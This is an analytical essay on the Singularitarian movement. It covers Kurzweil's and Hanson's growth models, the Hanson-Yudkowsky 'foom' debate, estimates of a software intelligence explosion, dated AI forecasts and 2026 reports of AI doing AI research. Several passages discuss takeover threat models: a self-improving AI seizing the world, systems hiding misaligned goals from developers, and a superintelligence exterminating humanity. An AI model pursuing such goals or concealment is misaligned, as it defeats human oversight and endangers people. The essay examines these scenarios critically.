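Kurzweil counts self-improving machines as one more stage in a long evolutionary process, and his account does not need a machine that improves itself without human help. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he argues that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Cells took billions of years to appear, later forms of life took less time, and human technology now changes within a few years.

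His mathematical model assumes that the computing power a dollar buys, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. It also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*, since better computers help people design the next ones. Each quantity therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so progress is exponential and never faster. In the terms used above, *r* is exactly 1, because computing power doubles whenever the accumulated knowledge doubles.

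Kurzweil believed that real progress had been faster than this. He plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To explain this acceleration, he factored in the amount that people spend on computing, which was also growing exponentially. Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power, which produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially.

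Kurzweil's printed solution to these equations is a mistake. Its exponent rises with the square of time, so its growth rate would increase only linearly. The curve he fitted to the historical data does have the right form, and its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to about fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. Computing power on that curve still stays finite at every date, unlike in Worley's loop. Kurzweil made this point himself, writing that the Singularity would look like a break only to people with today's limited minds.

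A common objection is that exponential trends run out of resources. Kurzweil answered that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling-off, and that a new technology takes over as the old one slows. He counted five technologies in computing, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 census to integrated circuits. This is a fair description of the past, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will always be ready. Another weakness of his model is that the extra acceleration comes from growing spending. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, and if it only kept pace with a slowly growing economy, much of the acceleration would disappear.

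Kurzweil also disagrees with Yudkowsky about who would become more intelligent. He expects researchers to scan the human brain in detail, copy its methods into computers, and then link computers to living brains through robots the size of blood cells. *The Singularity Is Near* describes the outcome as an intimate merger. People would become more intelligent along with their machines, so a separate machine species need never leave humanity behind. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on a website of Kurzweil's writings, objects that he "finesses" the problem of runaway AI by assuming that machines modelled on brains would come with human values. The essay argues that a program that learns for itself might arrive before anyone has copied a brain.

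Kurzweil accepted that an AI able to improve its own design would eventually improve at a runaway pace, but he thought this would take time. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall could not do much to improve human intelligence, even with the brain's design in front of them, whereas a hundred scientists and engineers might. A machine that could pass for an average person would resemble the people from the mall, so he left about fifteen years between human-level AI and the full Singularity. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks average human intelligence is enough to start an explosion. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's design for an AI that would specialise in programming from the beginning and might be an expert engineer long before it could pass for a person.

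### Hanson's accelerating economy

Hanson agrees that change could become extremely fast, but he expects the gains to spread through the whole economy. A larger economy can explore more innovations, and those innovations make it grow. He bases his forecast on two earlier changes in the growth rate, the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Econlib (2008), an economics website, quotes his estimate that another such change would make growth 60 to 250 times faster. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he concluded that it would soon double every week to every month. His multipliers imply a slower doubling time of about three weeks to three months, which would still be far outside human experience.

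He also estimated how suddenly the change would arrive. If it matched the relative pace of the Industrial Revolution, then about three years after the first clear sign of unusual growth, the economy would be doubling every year. Two years later it could be a million times larger. A change as abrupt as the shift to farming would be faster still.

He has in mind brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its working. The result would be a software worker with a human's skills. Today it takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker, so labour cannot expand nearly as fast as factories can. Anyone with a computer could copy an emulated worker, so the workforce could grow as quickly as the supply of computers, even if no mind were more intelligent than a human one.

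Hanson had objected to faster scenarios since the 1998 exchange. When Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that laboratories would soon produce ideas far faster than society could use them, Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which the economy could absorb them had long limited growth. That is good evidence about ordinary inventions, such as machines that companies must buy and workers must learn to use. It applies less well to an AI laboratory that uses its own inventions to make the next ones, because the laboratory need not persuade anyone outside to adopt them.

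The forecast rests on only two earlier transitions. They show that growth rates can jump by large factors, but two cases are too few to establish how large a third would be, or that there will be one.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over these views at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which collects the exchange, describes the central question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom" in the debate's slang. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

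Yudkowsky predicted that one AI project would build a system that could improve itself, and that within weeks or even hours the system would be powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected many companies to hold pieces of the technology and to buy, sell and copy improvements, so that no project could get far ahead of the rest of the world combined. Both expected enormous change. They disagreed mainly about whether it would begin in one place and how much an AI could achieve without outside help.

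Hanson and Yudkowsky also relied on different evidence. Hanson used the history of economic growth, in which innovations had usually leaked to competitors and each had contributed only a little. Yudkowsky replied that economic history covers only people with the same kind of brain, so it cannot show what happens when the brain improves. His main evidence was the evolution of humans from apes. Human brains are a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have reached the Moon.

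Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Eurisko showed. Hanson noted that Lenat had moved on from Eurisko to Cyc, a project to give a computer an enormous stock of everyday knowledge. Lenat had concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and Hanson took this to mean that clever design matters less than accumulated content. Since content takes a long time to gather and is easy to share, he expected an AI that depended on it to improve gradually and along with its competitors. Yudkowsky accepted that Eurisko's progress had stalled. He thought its improvements had led to too few further improvements to keep the process going, and that a better design could pass the threshold at which they led to enough.

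Neither man's evidence could settle the question. The comparison with apes shows that a modest change to a brain can have huge effects, but those effects took a very long time to appear and depended on language and culture, which let humans accumulate knowledge as a group. Hanson could therefore argue that the example partly supported his own view. His economic record, however, includes no inventors who could redesign their own minds. Eurisko is a single example of a program that stopped improving, and it had very little computing power.

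Yudkowsky tried to make the disagreement more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that MIRI included in the ebook. He identified the central issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He considered evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs. He argued, for example, that larger brains need more energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging them for millions of years unless each increase had helped survival enough to outweigh that need. This suggests that the returns did not fall off sharply, at least between apes and humans. It is much weaker evidence about returns above the human level, and a benefit to survival is not the same as a benefit to research.

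Yudkowsky mainly proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that others could check which curves were inconsistent with the historical record. Researchers have since done something similar, using data on software rather than primate evolution.

### An explosion in software alone

The strongest modern version of the argument does not rely on new hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Better algorithms get more capability out of each chip, so the same chips could run more AI researchers, or better ones, who would find still better algorithms. Manufacturing, the clearest obstacle to Worley's version, would not delay this loop.

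The outcome depends on *r* for software. The research group Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of program in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). The estimate was roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, below the threshold, and roughly 1.4 for image recognition, above it. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

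The table for the hardware loop shows how wide that range is. At 1.2, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the one before, and all the doublings together would take about nine times as long as the first. At 3.6, each would take about 39% less time. At 0.4, each would take nearly three times as long as the last, and progress would soon become very slow. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. These probabilities depend heavily on their judgement, because the available data cannot establish with any confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

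Critics of this argument often point to the computing power that experiments need. AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson treat this as a serious obstacle, along with the months it takes to train a large model from scratch. They answer that AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and reuse existing models. Better algorithms would also allow more experiments on the same hardware.

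Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their first model the two were substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model accounted for the increasing computing power that experiments near the frontier need as the leading models grow. In that model the two were complements, so extra researchers would soon be of little use without extra chips.

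The two results lead to opposite conclusions about a software-only explosion, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between them. The objection also casts doubt on the estimates of *r*. Researchers and computing power both increased in the years those estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the additional chips. An explosion that also included new chips, power stations and factories would avoid this limit, but it would have to wait for people or machines to build them.

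### The time available to correct mistakes

The speed of a takeoff matters for safety because it determines how long people have to notice that something has gone wrong and respond. Suppose the developers of a self-improving AI need six months to test each version properly. If its ability doubles steadily every 24 months, they can finish testing long before the next version arrives. In Worley's loop, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the fourth takes only three months. The last five of the first ten doublings take about six weeks in total, so the developers would have the least time to test when the system was gaining ability fastest.

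How quickly developers can correct a mistake also depends on its type. They can repair an error that causes visible harm, such as faulty code that crashes a network. But if a system has the wrong goals and hides them, they may need several generations of tests and research to find out. A hard takeoff might leave no chance to learn from a failure in a weaker system before a much stronger one had the same fault. A soft takeoff would provide that chance, but only if the weaker systems failed in similar ways and the developers were willing to stop.

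A takeoff that spreads through the economy could still be very fast. If Hanson's economy doubled every month, it would grow about a thousand-fold in ten months, too fast for any parliament to keep up. His scenario is less dangerous than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because there would be many systems with different owners, and if one failed, the others might contain the damage. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single system would be so far ahead that nobody else could correct its mistakes.

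## How the movement's forecasts compare with the record

Several members of the movement predicted when machines would surpass people, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. A missed date casts doubt on how well the forecaster understood what self-improvement requires. It does not refute the belief in self-improving machines, because the process could be real and take longer than expected. Testing that belief requires evidence on whether AI systems speed up AI research, and the leading AI companies published relevant figures in 2026.

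### Dated forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes Kurzweil's claim about 2029, which concerns the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

| Forecast | Claim | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Failed |
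| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years"; a surprise if "before 2005 or after 2030" | The thirty years ended in 2023; the range is open until the end of 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | A seed AI project finished by 2010, "with 2005 being preferable" | Target missed; he called it a deadline and "not the most likely date" |
| Worley, undated | Earliest hard takeoff between 2005 and 2010; all members' dates fall before "somewhere around 2030" | Earliest dates failed; the latest are open |
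| Worley, undated | A brute-force search for the right program possible "by 2040 at the latest" | Open |
| Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Good's forecast is the clearest failure. One miss proves little, since anyone who calls an event more probable than not may still give it nearly even odds of not happening. But Good made several forecasts, which Muehlhauser (2016) traced in a history of AI prediction for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central dates were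 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them, so the wait he predicted was no shorter in 1970 than in 1959. In 1959 he also thought it "odds on" that someone would build the artificial brain within a hundred years, and that forecast is still open.

Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and he gave calendar dates to avoid being accused of the same vagueness. It seems fairest to judge him by 2030, the date he gave to make "thirty years" more specific.

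He also described what people would see if no Singularity were coming. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and its performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going until at least 2014, so this sign did not appear on time. That counts slightly in his favour, although chips can improve for decades without anyone knowing how to build a mind on them.

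Yudkowsky described 2010 as "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", by which he mainly meant nanotechnology. His project missed that deadline, though he had never said it would probably succeed. His assumption that the danger was near held up less well. He wrote that people could not count on delaying until 2020, but 2020 passed without any nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity. He had allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, as nanotechnology did.

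Worley reported other members' dates as well as his own opinion. He wrote that most Singularitarians agreed that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it. This condition could make the forecast hard to refute, because it explains a miss in advance. But any survivors would notice such a disaster, so reaching 2031 with neither a Singularity nor a disaster would count against these members. The claim about 2040 is harder to check, because it is only that a search through possible programs "should be possible" by then.

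Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, but whether one does depends on how hard the test is. Alan Turing expected machines to pass about 30% of the time by 2000. Current chatbots could probably fool an ordinary judge for a few minutes, but an expert with several hours would be much harder to fool. Unlike Good, who repeatedly moved his date, Kurzweil has kept his. He calls the prediction one of his "key (and consistent)" ones, and 2029 is now three years away.

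### Studies of past predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala tested the complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. They used 95 dated predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature since 1950, and reduced each to a single date for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when a predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. In 34 of the 95, the predicted date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they followed much the same pattern as the rest.

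Critics also accuse predictors of expecting AI just in time to save them from death, which makes the Singularity a "Rapture of the Nerds". Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of a corrected version of the data, found almost no correlation (r = −0.017) between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was. Members may still hope that the Singularity will save them, but that hope does not seem to determine the dates they predict.

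One of the study's main conclusions, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", a label that covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who cited experts. Good and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

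Armstrong then compared the predictions by occupation. Of those from researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% put human-level AI between 10 and 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. AI Impacts kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2030 for the six futurists.

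The people closest to the movement therefore expected AI soonest. They may have known more about it, or they may have chosen the subject because they already thought it was near, and these data don't show which. People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from those who are asked for one. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements from similar groups.

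The 95 predictions are far from 95 independent opinions. Muehlhauser estimated that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Some of the agreement on "about twenty years" may come from forecasters reading each other's work and talking to each other.

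The comparison with failed predictions is also weak. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that Armstrong and Sotala compared failed predictions with the whole collection, rather than old predictions with new ones. These comparisons differ because an old prediction, such as one made in 1960 for 2050, may not have failed. When AI Impacts separated predictions by date, the six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but predictions from before 2000 looked similar to later ones.

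The field's early optimism is also easy to exaggerate. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied making one of the boldest forecasts of a fast takeoff on record, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970. The magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years and would educate itself to genius level in a few more months. Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in the article. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

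The most useful part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper may be its explanation of why such forecasts go wrong. Experts predict well when they get quick feedback, but nobody gets feedback on when a machine that has never existed will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new ideas, which they can hardly forecast at all. Moore's law is the best example of the first kind. Mathematicians seldom say when someone will solve a famous problem because the solution depends on new ideas.

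Much of the movement's forecasting assumes that AI will advance predictably as computing power grows. Vinge based his date largely on hardware trends, although he expected many false starts in the software. Kurzweil extended curves of computing power. Such forecasts assume that enough computing power will produce intelligence without new ideas whose timing nobody can predict. This assumption looks more plausible than it did in 2012, because developers have since built much more capable systems by training them on more chips and more data. Their progress does not show that the same approach will produce an ultraintelligent machine.

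Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that all predictions need wider margins of error. If nobody can date human-level AI reliably, it could arrive sooner than expected as well as later, though sceptics sometimes take the poor record as evidence that it is far off.

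### How much AI research AI does

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. The two levels that matter most are AL3 and AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

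Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but by Anthropic's own account none was yet at AL5. At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement, which is close to what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

Anthropic took the scale for this measurement from outside, but it supplied the tasks, the records and the models that did the scoring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models then assigned the levels on the scale. A model might overrate work by a similar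 model, and nobody outside the company could check whether this had happened. But an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as lenient scoring if Anthropic applied the same standard in both months.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures shares of work, not speed. Suppose the 26% of work attributed to Claude once took 26% of the staff's time, and Claude now does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job would then go only about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

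Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman had said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI said it had reached the first of these goals, but it had set and defined the goal itself, and Fortune (2026) noted that it had succeeded "according to its own metrics".

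OpenAI also published figures on its researchers' use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI computing a day at the company's public prices. These figures show heavy use, but an agent that runs for eight hours has not necessarily done a day's useful work. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding advice sessions because attendance had fallen. This evidence is less direct but may be more convincing, since people had apparently found that the agents could solve their problems.

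The same document contains good reasons for caution. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. Each experimenter ran more experiments than ever, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI alone. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

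### Time horizons and outside tests

METR, a research organisation outside the AI companies, measures AI models by their "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to a fifth, a small change compared with the sixty-fold increase.

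*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The 16 hours are how long the tasks would take a person. The model may finish much sooner, and it still fails about half the time on tasks of that length. The trend cannot be used to tell whether AI caused its own improvement, because the companies were adding chips and researchers throughout.

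In CORE-Bench, another test in Anthropic's account, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful, but someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder part by giving agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's figures, in which agents did much more of the coding than of the planning.

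The overall pace of research has changed less than the amount of work that AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. In the same month Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Both findings are compatible with AI leading a large share of the work if people remain the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, for example, that Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

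According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible futures. Progress could level off, AI could multiply what people do while they still direct it, or AI could take over its own development entirely. Anthropic places itself on the second path, which is a fair description of the evidence so far. AI now contributes to the design of better AI, as Good predicted, but nobody has shown that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

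### A test of the belief

The belief in self-improving machines implies a testable prediction. If AI improves AI strongly enough to cause an intelligence explosion, progress should speed up even with the same number of human researchers and the same computing power. Faster progress with more researchers and more computing power would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because those increases could explain the speedup.

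Suppose a company held both fixed and measured how long it took to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. If the first halving took twelve months, the second ten and the third eight, better AI would be the most likely explanation, and the returns parameter *r* would be greater than 1. If the halvings took twelve, fourteen and seventeen months even though AI did nearly all the research, the feedback would be too weak for an explosion in software alone. The company would need to measure several halvings to tell, because one quick improvement could be luck.

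The fixed computing power would have to include the chips that run the AI researchers. Otherwise the company could add thousands of agents and count the gains from extra computing power as self-improvement. The test would also have to use tasks that the systems had not trained on, or better scores might reflect practice.

No company has a commercial reason to stop buying chips for several years, so researchers will probably have to estimate the effect from companies' ordinary records, by working out how much of the progress the extra chips and staff explain. Outsiders would need access to those records. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data similar to what its own employees have, which could make such an estimate possible.

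Slow progress today would not refute the belief, because people still direct most of the research. The strongest evidence against it would be a company where AI did almost all the research and progress still failed to accelerate. Believers should say in advance how much of the work AI must do before they expect acceleration. Otherwise, they can answer every disappointing result by saying the research was not yet automated enough.

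## The founding view that a fast singularity is the safest

The first activist Singularitarians thought humanity might well die out, and concluded that they should hasten the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he published in January 2000 and revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He meant that it should arrive soon, not that the takeoff should be short. He later rejected this view, but people still use some of its arguments.

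### The argument for hurrying

Yudkowsky made most of the argument under a principle he called Solidarity:

1. Someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, whatever safeguards are in place.
2. The superweapon would probably come from nanotechnology, and a war fought with it could kill everyone.
3. A superintelligence could have a conscience, so at least it would not be blindly destructive.
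4. Delay would not change these options, and many people now alive would die of old age in the meantime.
5. A long delay would require coercion, which would push the work into secret, probably in rogue states or terrorist groups.
6. People should therefore create superintelligence as soon as possible, so that it comes before the superweapon.

The fourth step was partly personal, because all four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were alive and he wanted them to live to see the Singularity. Elsewhere in the document he cited the 150,000 deaths that occur every day, about 55 million a year, as a reason to want the Singularity. He did not use the figure to argue against delay, but it shows how much he thought was at stake.

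He supported the first step by arguing that somebody would enhance a human brain or build an AI within a thousand years, and that evolution would produce superintelligence within a million. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to hurry, since something that is bound to happen within a thousand years could wait another fifty. He also cited the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. He took it to mean that something happens to every intelligent species, including any that tried to avoid it. But he admitted that no outcome he could think of, including a successful Singularity, would explain the absence of other civilisations, so the paradox gives no reason to prefer hurrying to waiting.

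### The race against nanotechnology

The case for hurrying therefore depends on a deadline, which Yudkowsky estimated in *The Plan to Singularity*. For each technology, he guessed when it would arrive if progress continued at the current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and the uploading of human minds in 2040. Without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would therefore come about ten years before AI. He thought extra money and effort could speed up AI enough for it to arrive first, but not uploading.

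He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that the new weapons would lack them. Because he predicted that the world would be destroyed without intervention, he thought people were in no position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got.

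Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. He suggested designing space stations in advance, so that some people could survive a nanotechnological war. He also wanted a crude seed AI ready to run on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In case of a nuclear war, he proposed storing what researchers knew about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia.

If his dates had been right, hurrying would have been reasonable, because even a dangerous AI can be less risky than near-certain destruction. But the dates were guesses, and the weapons he feared had not appeared by the end of 2020. He also admitted that he found it hard to picture the steps from nanotechnology to war.

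The trade-off behind his argument appears in a later model by Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). It compares the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose a superintelligence built today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and other dangers carry a 2% risk of extinction each year. Waiting a year improves humanity's chances if a year of research would bring the AI risk below about 49%. If the other dangers carried a 10% annual risk, the AI risk would have to fall below about 44%. The case for hurrying is therefore strong only if the other dangers are severe or if waiting does little to make AI safer.

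### A high risk that research would lower

In the movement's own guide for newcomers, Worley implied that waiting would make AI much safer. He wrote that the chances of the Singularity going wrong were "currently seen as high", because nobody had enough experience writing a general intelligence to do it safely. He thought some dangers would be easy to avoid, such as a stupid AI that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of him. He was more worried about an evil AI that took all matter and energy for its own use.

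Worley expected the danger to fall significantly within a few years, as researchers worked out how to build Friendly AI, whose goals would stay good for humans as it improved itself. He claimed that research into the Singularity "both brings it closer and makes it safer". He said this was no reason to delay, and wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible" because it would save millions of lives.

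These two aims conflict if the risk is high and falling. If the Singularity would have ended death altogether, a year's delay would have let roughly 0.9% of the approximately six billion people alive in 2000 die. If every death counts equally, a year's wait was worth it as long as it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 50% would have justified waiting about eleven years. Worley predicted a significant fall much sooner than that, so by his own account waiting made sense, unless a nanotechnological war was close.

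His claim that the same research both brings self-improving AI closer and makes it safer is also too simple. A faster processor brings such an AI closer without improving its goals. Research lowers the risk only if safety improves quickly enough to keep up with the AI's abilities, and the guide gives no evidence that it would.

### Conscience and the "Shiva-Singularity"

The third step of Yudkowsky's argument is too hasty. A superintelligence could have a conscience, unlike a bomb, but people can't count on it having one. An AI whose goals had no place for people might kill everyone on purpose, even though it would not be blindly destructive.

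Yudkowsky's best outcome was "Apotheosis", in which every human could go on growing in mind and ability forever. He accepted that this might be impossible, because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people into "spare atoms". He had once been sure that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical. In 2001 he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness to a human.

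He then considered the worst case, in which people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including him. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity" and argued that people might still have reason to pursue it together. He thought that if they died creating a superior mind, their deaths would be "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar".

Critics could easily, but unfairly, quote this as a wish for human extinction. Yudkowsky said that the prospect was much less attractive than Apotheosis, and he discussed it partly because he thought people forecast better once they have faced the outcomes that frighten them. Still, the comparison with old age is a poor one, because people who die of old age can leave children and a civilisation behind, while a Shiva-Singularity would leave no people at all. The passage also weakens his claim to be arguing for survival,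 because if even certain extinction might be acceptable, no estimate of the danger could show that the project should stop. Some later writers accepted human replacement far more readily.

### The principle of Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky was convinced that nanotechnology would lead to a very short global war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. He first suggested a principle against such measures on a mailing list in September 1999, after another member, Edwin Evans, asked whether governments could postpone the danger by making nanotechnology illegal. Evans thought a ban might work quite well, because developing the technology would take so much money and organisation.

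Yudkowsky's reply, *Principle of Nonsuppression* (1999), described two problems with suppressing technology. He had just read the principles of the Transtopians, a group that feared AI and wanted to curb research on it if necessary. If they succeeded, he might have to push for restrictions on nanotechnology in return, and the two sides would be too busy sabotaging each other to prevent a disaster. A ban might also mean that Iraq got nanotechnology instead of the United States, or force AI researchers to work in secret, where the public could not supervise them or correct their mistakes.

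He expanded this into four reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles*:

- **Cooperation.** Someone who loves one technology and fears another will usually find a person with the opposite view. Both gain more by leaving each other alone.
- **Rogue developers.** If the western democracies slow down, less scrupulous states or terrorists will develop the technology instead.
- **The spread of fear.** Politicians who learn enough to regulate nanotechnology will go on to regulate AI and everything else the movement wants.
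- **Ignorance.** Nobody understands the future well enough to know which technologies to suppress. AI might turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology can supply.

The principle ruled out starting a campaign of suppression, but members could fight back against anyone who tried to suppress their work. They could also try to persuade people to abandon a technology, since suppression meant only coercion or an attempt to crush a competitor. Yudkowsky favoured stopping a dangerous technology from spreading once it existed, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons.

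He interpreted this last exception broadly. On the list on 2 September 1999, a member quoted Yudkowsky as saying that Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, should conquer the world as soon as it had the technology, to stop anyone else from getting it. The member replied that his greatest fear about the future was "control freaks" who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from bad people. Yudkowsky's position may be compatible with the wording of the principle, but it is hard to reconcile with his fourth reason, because anyone who can't be trusted to decide which research to stop can hardly be trusted to conquer the world.

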